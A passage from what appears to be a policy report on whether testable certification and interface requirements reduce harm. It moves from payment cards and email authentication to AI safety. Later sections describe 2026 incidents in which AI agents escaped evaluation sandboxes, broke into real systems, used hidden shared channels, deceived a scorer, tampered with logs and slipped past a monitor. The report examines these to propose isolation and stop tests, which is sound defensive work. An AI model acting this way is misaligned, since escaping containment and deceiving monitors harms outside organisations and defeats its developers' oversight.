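4. Set the minimum scope in the scheme's rules. It should include every export route and file format, with the settings that customers get by default. Print any assumptions about the surroundings on the certificate.
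5. Test the files that the finished product exports, even if its signing library already has a certificate.
6. Publish the test suite and the result for every clause, including the passes, so that silence can't be mistaken for approval.
7. Tie the certificate to a version and rerun the automated tests on each release. Let makers ship urgent security fixes at once and retest within, say, 14 days. Require a full review every year, by a different laboratory every second time.
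8. Keep a searchable list of the libraries, chips and certificate authorities in each product, so that the scheme can warn every affected maker on the day someone reports a flaw.
9. Require makers to report a break-in or stolen key within a fixed time, such as 72 hours, and to keep their signing logs where an intruder on the signing server can't alter them.
10. Name the person who can suspend a certificate, and the evidence needed. Publish the reason for each withdrawal, in a form that software can check. Ask customers who can't do without the product to arrange a substitute in advance.
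11. Word the mark narrowly. "Signs exported images, version 4.2" is harder to misread than "Trusted AI".
12. Once a year, compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, as Edelman did. If the certified ones are worse, stop issuing certificates until someone has found out why.

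## Measuring whether a passed test reduced harm

A *compliance rate* is the share of products or messages that follow a rule. A certification scheme can report a 95% compliance rate without showing that anyone is safer. To find out whether the rule reduced harm, an evaluator has to count the harm, such as money stolen or files leaked, and compare it with what would have happened without the rule. The evaluator also has to look for *displacement*, harm that moves to a place the rule doesn't cover.

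Suppose Calder's northern branches adopt Clause H, which requires a person to approve every message an agent sends outside the bank, and the southern branches make no change.

| Customer files leaked per year | North, before | North, after | South, before | South, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By email | 40 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Through shared web links | 5 | 17 | 5 | 5 |

Email leaks fell by 30 in the north and by 10 in the south, so the clause probably prevented about 20. Leaks through web links rose by 12 in the north only, perhaps because sending a link was quicker than getting approval. The net benefit is about 8 fewer leaked files a year, although every northern application passed its test. This calculation assumes that the two regions would have changed in the same way without the clause.

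### Payment chips

A card's magnetic stripe gives a shop's terminal the same data every time, so a thief who copies the data can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code for each transaction, which makes copying practically useless. Britain introduced chips with PINs in 2004. The early figures below come from Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, and the latest come from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*.

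| Losses on UK cards (£ million) | 2004 | 2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 169.8 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 54.1 | 109.8 |
| Remote purchases (online, phone and mail order) | 150.8 | 328.4 | 423.5 |

Losses at British shops fell by 67% between 2004 and 2009, according to Electronic Payments International's *A concerted effort to lower payments fraud in the UK*. Counterfeit losses rose at first, however, because criminals could still copy the magnetic stripe on British cards and use the copies abroad. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* reports that fraud in countries without chip cards had nearly doubled in two years. Counterfeiting collapsed only as those countries adopted chips too.

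Remote purchases don't use the chip, and losses on them rose by £273 million between 2004 and 2025, more than twice the £125 million fall in counterfeiting losses. Some of this rise is fraud displaced from counterfeiting, but people also buy far more online than they did in 2004. Total card fraud fell from 14p per £100 spent in 2004 to 12p in 2008 and 5.7p in 2025. The chip was one of several security measures over those years, so it can't account for the whole fall.

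American experience with chips was different. In October 2015, the card networks made most shops without a chip terminal liable for counterfeit fraud. The Kansas City Fed calculated that counterfeit debit card fraud on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks cost 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 and 9.1 cents in 2021. On the networks that traditionally require a PIN, it fell from 3.2 cents to 1.7 cents. In France and Australia, the figure was about 0.1 cents.

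One likely reason is that many American terminals read the stripe when a chip doesn't work, so a criminal can put a damaged chip on a counterfeit card. Visa (2019) announced that chips had helped cut counterfeit fraud by 87%. Both figures could be right if Visa counted only shops that had upgraded, because fraud could have moved to shops that hadn't.

The American data also show why an evaluator needs the trend from before a rule took effect. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* attributes a shift towards remote fraud to the chips, but *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found no surge. On the largest networks, remote fraud rose by 2.6 cents per $100 in the two years before the change and by less than 2 cents in the two years after. Criminals may have had little reason to switch to remote fraud while counterfeiting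 was still easy.

In the Federal Reserve's data from larger banks, remote purchases made up 54.3% of American debit card fraud by 2023, and counterfeit cards made up 17.5%. Fraud of all kinds cost 17.6 cents per $100, up from 7.8 cents in 2011. Cardholders bore 21.8% of the losses, up from less than 2% in 2011, so an evaluation should record who bears the losses as well as how large they are.

British bank transfers offer a more recent example of displacement. Many banks now check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. The check helps against scams that redirect a payment, such as a forged email with a solicitor's "new" bank details. According to UK Finance, these scams accounted for over half of the money lost in 2020 through transfers that victims were tricked into making, and just under a quarter in 2025. But total losses rose from £421 million to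 £576 million, because victims lost more to fraudsters they had meant to pay, for example for an investment they believed was genuine. Those payments pass the check because the name matches the account. Some of the investment and romance scams in the 2025 figures began years earlier, so the timing of the shift is less certain than its direction.

### Authentication of bulk email

Email's original design lets a sender put any address in the "From" field. Three later standards address this. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and DKIM adds a digital signature. DMARC checks that one of these matches the visible address and specifies what the receiving server should do if neither does.

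Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication from bulk senders in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* applies the rule to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025 and may now permanently reject messages that don't comply.

Valimail, which sells email authentication, reports Google's results for 2024 in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and senders sent 265 billion fewer. An earlier, weaker requirement had already reduced such messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

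These are large changes in compliance, but they don't measure harm. A shop that sent a million unsigned newsletters in 2023 and a million signed ones in 2024 accounts for a million of the reduction, yet its customers received the same newsletters.

Reported fraud changed much less. The FBI's complaint centre recorded losses of about $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024 from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier. These losses are a weak test of the rule because such criminals send few messages and mostly target company accounts. They can also hijack a real mailbox or register a domain that differs from the real one by a letter, and mail from either can pass authentication. A fairer test would compare how much money Gmail users lost to bulk messages with a forged domain before and after the rule. The mail providers are best placed to measure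 that.

### Signed caller ID

STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards for adding a signature to a phone call. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, explains how it works. The phone company that puts the call on the network signs the caller's number and adds a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows they have the right to use the number, a B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it can vouch for neither. The receiving company verifies the signature and can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or warn its own customer.

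The largest American phone companies had to adopt the system by June 2021. Five years later, many calls still arrive without a signature, partly because the system works only on internet-based networks. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, reports that the share of calls with signatures rose from 42.7% in March (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026*, 2026) to 54.8% in August (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). Signatures are missing mostly at smaller companies. TNS (2025), another vendor, found them on 84% of calls between the largest carriers but only 21% elsewhere.

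Robocallers can get signatures too. The companies that signed the most robocalls in August gave most of them an A and 27% a C. Some companies may have given the A without checking. But a robocaller who rents a number and gives a real name can legitimately get an A, because the grade doesn't cover what the caller says. The FCC now proposes stricter conditions for each grade and wants to cut off companies that let illegal calls through.

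Two measures of harm moved in opposite directions. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024. Over the same period, unwanted-call complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, fell by more than half. YouMail's total includes wanted calls, such as appointment reminders, and people may complain less because they have stopped answering. The call-signing rule also applied nationwide, so there is no obvious comparison group. Its clearest benefit is in tracing calls, because a signature identifies the company that signed the call and gives investigators a place to start.

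### Certificate Transparency

A browser accepts a website's certificate from any authority on its list, so a break-in at one authority, such as DigiNotar, can endanger every website. Certificate Transparency makes false certificates easier to find by recording certificates in public logs.

Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry, usually within 24 hours. The website presents these timestamps with its certificate, and browsers that enforce this requirement reject certificates without them.

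Each log is a *Merkle tree*. The log's software hashes every certificate, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, which it signs. Changing any certificate would change that final hash. In a log of 2²⁰ certificates, about a million, 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular certificate is there, because the tree has 20 layers of pairs. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Outsiders also need to compare the signed hashes they receive, in case an operator shows different logs to different people.

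In September 2015, Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Google found it in the logs within days, whereas DigiNotar's false Google certificate had gone unnoticed for seven weeks. Further searches revealed more mistakes, and Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in 2018. That year, Chrome and Apple also began requiring timestamps for all new public certificates. Firefox followed on desktop computers in February 2025.

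Somebody still has to read the logs. Starting in February 2024, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates came to light in September 2025. Cloudflare had missed them, although it runs its own service for monitoring the logs.

There is no good count of the people whose traffic attackers intercept, which is the harm that matters here. The evidence for Certificate Transparency is therefore that it helps site owners who watch for wrongly issued certificates discover them sooner. Certificate Transparency does much less against a fraudster who registers a lookalike domain and gets a genuine certificate for it.

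### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for organisations that have five basic security controls, including firewalls, prompt software updates and protection against malware. At the basic level, organisations assess themselves and an outside body reviews the assessment. The "Plus" level adds independent testing. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, by Anne W of the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps run the scheme, reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification. In October 2024, the cyber security minister used it to argue that the scheme was working, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

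Insurance claims are a better measure of harm than pass rates, but the comparison between certified and uncertified firms is doubtful. Certified firms may have been more careful to begin with. Some may also have forgotten the policy that came free with their certificate, while firms that chose and paid for a policy are more likely to claim on it.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that, even without the scheme, certified firms would have claimed at a fraction *s* of other firms' rate. They actually claim at 0.08 of that rate, so the scheme's own effect is

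1 − 0.08/*s*

The scheme prevented 84% of certified firms' claims if they would have claimed half as often anyway (*s* = 0.5), but only 20% if they would have claimed a tenth as often. Selection and differences in the policies could explain the whole gap only if they made certified firms less than a twelfth as likely to claim. Extra care alone probably couldn't do that, but forgotten policies might account for much of the gap. The scheme probably reduces claims, but by an unknown amount, likely less than 92%.

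The official evaluation doesn't establish how large the effect is. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. It didn't try to count successful attacks, because they can be rare and victims may not report them. Most certificate holders thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway, and the evaluation warns that they may be "more predisposed" to security. It also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined. That study is good evidence that the controls work, but not that the certificate causes firms to adopt them.

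Security incidents can also lead organisations to improve their controls. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows the same organisations over several years, found that those hit by a damaging incident were more likely to improve their adherence to the five controls afterwards. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified organisations could then make the scheme look worse than it is, because recent victims would join the certified group.

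A better study would use firms that certified because a customer or government contract required it, which is a common reason. An insurer could compare their claims before and after certification with those of similar firms whose contracts had no such requirement. Separately, only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, so even a very effective certificate could have had little effect on national losses.

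### Conditions for reducing harm

Four conditions help explain these results. Someone must be able to refuse whatever fails the check, the check must cover every transaction, the harm must depend on going through the checked point, and the attacker's alternatives must be difficult or expensive.

| Case | Who can refuse? | Is every transaction checked? | Must the harm pass the check? | Are alternatives costly? |
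|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in British shops | The bank | Nearly | Yes, for counterfeit cards | No, criminals can buy online |
| Chips in American shops | The bank | No, terminals may read the stripe | No | No |
| Bulk email | The mail provider | Yes, above 5,000 messages a day | Only if the sender forges a domain | No, a new domain is cheap |
| Caller ID | The phone company, but it seldom refuses for this reason alone | No, about half of calls are covered | No | No, robocallers can rent numbers |
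| Certificate Transparency | The browser | Yes, in enforcing browsers | Yes, for a false certificate | No, for ordinary phishing |
| Cyber Essentials | Some customers | No, the review is annual | No | No, attackers can pick another firm |

British chips and Certificate Transparency meet the first three conditions, and both reduced the particular harm they targeted. None of the six cases in the table meets the fourth condition, which is why displacement appears so often. However, it is easy to choose conditions that fit a handful of known cases, so predictions about newer requirements would test the conditions more strictly.

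### Predictions for credentials, labels and agents

Hardly anyone refuses a picture because it lacks a content credential, so a forger can post an unsigned one. The share of signed files could therefore rise as quickly as the share of authenticated email did without much reducing the number of people fooled by fake pictures. Credentials should work better where unsigned pictures are rejected, such as when an insurer accepts photographs of damage only from its own signing app. Edited photographs should then become rare, while staged damage and photographs of screens become more common. To test this, the insurer could randomly assign customers to the app or to ordinary uploads and compare the total cost of fraudulent claims in each group, since counting only edited photographs would miss a shift to other kinds of fraud. The investigators shouldn't know which group a claim came from.

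Labels meet fewer of the conditions. A platform can refuse or label a video, but audits have found that platforms miss much AI content, and a scammer can use a model that adds no mark. Labelling rules will probably put many more labels on harmless videos without measurably reducing the money lost to deepfake scams. California's duties for large platforms begin in January 2027. To test this prediction, researchers would need banks' and platforms' figures for deepfake scam losses per million users, in California and elsewhere, from well before that date. They would also need to know whether each victim saw a label. If platforms make the same changes nationwide, researchers would learn little by comparing states and should instead compare platforms that comply at different times. A clear fall in losses where labelling improved, with no matching rise in other scams, would contradict the prediction.

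Authorization for agents is the requirement most likely to reduce harm. A calendar server can refuse every request that lacks the right token, so a thief with a token for another service has to get past that check. Where buyers insist on authorization, theft by this route should fall steeply, as card counterfeiting did in British shops. But authorization is optional in MCP, and Zhou and colleagues found about 40% of remote servers open to anyone. Attackers will keep using those servers as long as they hold anything valuable, just as card counterfeiters kept using the magnetic stripe.

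Attacks that misuse a valid token, mainly through prompt injection, should then make up a growing share of incidents, just as remote purchases make up a growing share of card fraud. Spending limits such as AP2's mandates should reduce the average loss more than the number of incidents. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and similar checks with that effect on remote purchase fraud, where the average loss fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025 while cases more than doubled.

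To test these predictions, researchers need incident records that give the route (no token, a token for another service, or a valid token misused), the amount lost and the number of actions that agents performed. Companies will adopt the rules at different times, so researchers can compare early adopters with similar companies that haven't adopted them yet. If total losses per million actions fall no faster among the early adopters, the rules have only moved the harm, even if every server passes the travel-token test.

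## Judging which risks a testable requirement reaches

A drafter usually has to choose a requirement before anyone can measure its effect on fraud losses or leaked files. A practical way to choose is to list the steps from the first action to the harm itself, and ask at each step whether there is an interface a tester could check, such as a file transfer, a payment or a network connection, and whether whoever is causing the harm has to pass through it.

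The answers give a rough estimate of how much harm a requirement could prevent:

reduction = *r* × *c* × *s*

Here *r* is the share of harmful routes that cross the interface, *c* is the share of systems at the interface that comply, and *s* is the share of attempts that a complying system stops. With *r* = 0.8, *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.9, the reduction is 65%. If *r* is only 0.1 and the other two values stay the same, the reduction is 8%.

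These numbers are illustrative, and for most AI harms a drafter will have to guess all three. The formula is mainly useful for finding the weakest factor, which is often not the one a conformance test measures.

The estimate also assumes that nobody reacts to the rule. A 90% compliance rate makes *c* 0.9 only if attackers pick systems at random. If half of them look for a system that doesn't comply, the effective *c* falls to 0.45 and the estimate drops from 65% to 32%. If the rule shifts harm elsewhere, as happened with payment chips, *r* also falls.

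When estimating *s* for a catastrophe, the drafter should count the attackers who never get through rather than the attempts that fail, because one success may be enough to cause it. A check that stops 90% of fraudulent payments saves roughly 90% of the money, but an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts against the same check has an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

### Fraud, impersonation and untraceable agents

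Suppose a fraudster clones a young man's voice, phones his mother, who banks with Calder, and begs her for money.

| Step | What a tester could check | Does the fraudster have to cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clones the voice | The mark in the audio file | No, an open-weight model can leave it out |
| Makes the call | The signature on the caller's number | No, he can rent a number or use a messaging app |
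| Convinces her | Nothing | |
| Receives the money | The bank transfer | Usually, though he could ask for gift cards |

A perfect watermark would prevent almost none of this, because ordinary telephones don't check for one, so *s* is close to zero. Calder could instead hold every first payment to a new account for 24 hours. If 80% of these frauds use a bank transfer, 90% of banks adopt the delay and 30% of victims discover the fraud in time, losses fall by about 22%. The delay works equally well against a fraudster who imitates the voice himself.

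Impersonating an organisation is harder to prevent this way, because someone who fakes a video of Calder's chief executive announcing that the bank has run out of cash can post it unsigned. As with the insurer's signing app, a signature helps where someone rejects unsigned files, such as when the Northlight agency distributes Calder's announcements only if they carry Calder's signature.

Interface requirements are most directly useful against an *accountability harm*, a harm made worse because nobody can tell what happened, who did it or whether AI was involved. If an AI agent books 400 house viewings under false names, the estate agent loses a week's work and has nobody to complain to. A rule that every request from an AI agent must carry its operator's signed identifier would let the estate agent find out who ran it. A dishonest operator could disguise the AI agent as a person's web browser,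 so the rule works best on companies that mean to comply. The rule is still worth having, since Anthropic and OpenAI ran the agents in the Philadelphia and Medicare cases, and neither company was trying to hide.

### Where catastrophic chains cross an interface

*Catastrophic risk* means the risk of mass casualties, or of losing control of AI systems, on a scale that is hard or impossible to reverse. California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It counts only incidents in which an advanced model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

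In a loss of control, a model might choose a harmful course of action, escape its developer's environment, copy itself to other computers and continue when people try to stop it. Interface tests cannot check the first step because it happens inside the model. The other steps involve a network connection, a large outbound transfer and a stop command, which a tester can check.

A model's advice about weapons does cross a boundary, but deciding whether an answer would help a weapon-maker takes judgement, so refusing to give such help is a behavioural property. Materials are easier to check. Some routes to a biological weapon depend on ordering synthetic DNA, and the supplier can screen the order. Screening DNA orders doesn't address chemical or nuclear weapons, so *r* can be high for one kind of weapon and low for weapons as a whole.

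Large cyberattacks have the opposite problem. Nearly every attack from outside has to get past the victim's logins and access rules, so *r* is high. But attackers concentrate on finding faults in those controls, and an AI model that helps them find faults faster lowers *s*.

### The case that interface rules deliver only accountability

A sceptic can accept everything said so far about credentials and logs and still argue that such rules will help investigators after a catastrophe but won't make one less likely. Parts of this argument come from different sources, including some of the companies the rules would cover.

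The most dangerous people won't comply with testable requirements. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out logs, marks and limits on use. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the hacking ability of its own research models soon, and warns that people may use that ability deliberately. California's legislature also found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may require another law.

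The danger also lies in what a model decides. Anthropic wrote in September 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems, that secure infrastructure will always be only one of several layers of defence, and that Claude should behave properly when the others fail. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI considered its own incident as much a failure of *alignment* (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as of security.

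Finally, the sceptic argues that passing a test can make people careless. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that the company had tested and validated.

Both companies have since tightened their interface checks, and neither concludes that such checks are pointless. The disagreement depends largely on who or what is likely to cause the catastrophe. Rules for AI companies will seldom apply to a terrorist with an open-weight model. But if the cause is a careful company's most capable model, acting in a way that nobody at the company wanted, the company controls the network around the model and has good reason to check it.

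A model's decision can't hurt anyone until something leaves the machine, so testing the machine's connections can help prevent some of the harm from bad decisions. Such a test doesn't help with output that people want, because an isolated model can still give its developers faulty code or bad advice that they then use.

### Would an isolation test have caught the 2026 incidents?

Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack, with the safeguards that protect ordinary customers switched off. A drafter could require a simple test before every such evaluation:

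*Clause I. Before each evaluation of a model without its normal safeguards, the developer MUST try to reach an outside server from every machine that the model can use. The evaluation MUST NOT start if any attempt succeeds.*

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's network. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open in environments built by an outside partner, and neither Anthropic nor the partner knew. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations and, in the worst case, reached several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

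Clause I would almost certainly have prevented all four incidents, because the path was open and a tester's attempt to connect would have succeeded. The tester would have had to connect from the machines Claude actually used, not similar ones. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and its September assessment states that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

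Sampling the model's behaviour would have been a poor substitute for a connection test. Anthropic's first review found six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had attacked real systems. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Automated monitoring can also fail because of the model's reasoning, which cannot change the result of a connection test. When Anthropic later tried a new monitor on the transcripts, it missed the most serious case because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

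The models' conduct still mattered. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic isn't sure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, but 30% is far too high to rely on training instead of isolation.

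OpenAI's case is harder. According to OpenAI (2026), its test environment gave the models no direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal package service, which was connected to the internet. The models found previously unknown flaws in that service, got online through it and broke into Hugging Face. A tester who tried to reach an outside server from the test environment would probably have failed, as intended, so the environment would have passed Clause I.

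If the rule had also forbidden the sandbox to connect to any machine with its own internet access, the sandbox would have failed on the first day because of its connection to the package service, and nobody would have needed to know about the flaws. This stricter rule would be less convenient, because staff would have to load every package onto a disconnected server in advance.

The clause should cover connections between sandboxes too. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned shared channel. A tester could leave a harmless file in one sandbox and look for it from another. This test might well have found the channel in May, when agents began leaving each other files in the package service.

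OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent with internet access that it shouldn't have had. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Suppose a rule had required any forbidden connection to stop all evaluations on the same infrastructure until a named person approved a restart. That rule would have applied six weeks before the break-in. If the repair had left other flaws, the rule might only have delayed the incident, but someone with the authority to act would have learned of the May sighting.

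OpenAI now plans to use its own models to attack its isolation continuously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to first have the model under test try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Both are worthwhile ways to look for unknown flaws, but a clean result depends on the attacker's skill, and next year's model may find flaws that this year's missed. Isolation can therefore be tested pass or fail for misconfigurations, but only estimated for other flaws. Misconfigurations are easy to test for and common enough to justify doing so. When Anthropic reviewed its own sandboxes, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

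### Model weights, stop functions, chips and DNA orders

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. The weights take up so much storage that a limit on outbound data can slow a theft. Suppose they fill 1 terabyte and the service sends its customers 10 billion tokens of text a day, or about 40 gigabytes. If the developer caps outbound data at that level, a thief who uses 1% of the traffic needs 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, to copy them. A tester can try to send a dummy file that exceeds the cap and check that the transfer stops. The tester also has to look for connections that the cap doesn't cover, such as one for maintenance. A network limit can't prevent an employee from carrying out the weights on a disk.

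The public evidence for this defence is thin. Anthropic reports that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, but it has not published test results. The company's July incidents don't show whether the defence works, because Claude did not try to copy itself out.

A stop function is easy to test when the agents don't interfere with it. The tester starts 1,000 agents on harmless work, orders them to stop and times how long the last one takes. Any programs the agents have started on other machines must stop too. It is harder to show that the function would work against an agent that had taken over the machines carrying out the order. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Such access might let an agent interfere with a stop order, but OpenAI still began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, the day its security alert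 went off.

Since then, OpenAI has told its staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An unannounced practice alert would test whether they meet that deadline. The model may also need a way to stop. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A tester should set an impossible task and check that the model can abort it.

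In *hardware attestation*, a chip signs a statement about itself, such as which software it is running. A tester can alter the chip's software or replay an old statement, and confirm that the program checking the statements rejects the result. Attestation could become important if companies or governments agree to limit AI training and want to check on each other. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinating the pace of AI development.

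An agreement might limit training runs to 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's law begins to apply. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach that limit in about 29 days. The inspector would need accurate counts from nearly all of them, plus a list of every chip the developer owns, because the inspector would get no signed count from an unlisted chip.

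Attestation already works for cloud customers who want to know what software a rented server is running. Using it to verify an agreement is harder, because the party under suspicion owns the chips and can take them apart. EUCLEAK showed that someone with physical access could extract a private key from a chip that had passed many evaluations.

Screening DNA orders is the best answer to the argument about open-weight models, because a person who needs synthetic DNA still has to get it from somewhere, whichever model gave the advice. Suppliers compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An authorised tester can place a trial order that the supplier should refuse and see whether it arrives.

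Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them. Screening was largely voluntary at the time. If 80% of the routes that need synthetic DNA go through such suppliers, and only 2 in 38 stop the order, the formula gives a risk reduction of about 4%. Raising the share stopped to 81%, as in the first example (0.9 × 0.9), would increase the reduction to 65%. A legal requirement with regular trial orders could improve compliance and screening quality, which are the weak factors here. Some buyers would then look for a supplier in a country without the rule.

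### What three state laws make checkable

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the final text of the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) summarises the reporting duties in Illinois's SB 315.

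| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
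| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A regulator can quickly check whether a framework is on the developer's website, whether it covers the ten topics that SB 53 lists, and whether a report arrived on time. These checks don't establish that the model is safe. For example, SB 53 requires the developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't set any, so two developers with very different thresholds can both comply. The legislature wanted more transparency, but acknowledged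 that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

The laws also require a developer to follow the framework it publishes. If a company wrote Clause I into its framework and then started an evaluation without the connection test, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that promised only "appropriate isolation" would be much harder to penalise, so the law gives cautious legal departments a reason to keep frameworks vague. New York's version may discourage this a little, since it requires developers to describe their methods "in detail". The penalty is unlikely to be decisive, because $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

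Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini says the auditor gets unredacted documents and must report whether the developer "substantially complied". Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper (2026) says it covers only the section on frameworks, whereas Skadden, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), says it includes the Act's obligations in general and the developer's internal controls.

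On either reading, the developer hires the auditor. It also writes much of the document that the auditor checks it against, like a vendor writing a Common Criteria Security Target. The audit should catch a developer that ignores its own promises, but it gives less protection against one that promised too little.

Incident reporting has a similar limit. Whether a developer met a deadline can be tested pass or fail, but whether an event counts as a "critical safety incident" often can't. In California and New York, three of the four definitions require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to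 provoke it.

Anthropic's four incidents probably meet none of these definitions, since nobody reported an injury and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The Hugging Face incident might meet one. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to deceive the program that scored them and to tamper with logs, but lawyers could dispute whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. Both companies published accounts anyway, but a less forthcoming developer could decide that it had nothing to report.

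A legislature could add a trigger that takes less judgement, such as any unauthorised access by a developer's model to someone else's computer. All four of Anthropic's incidents and the Hugging Face breach would have met it.
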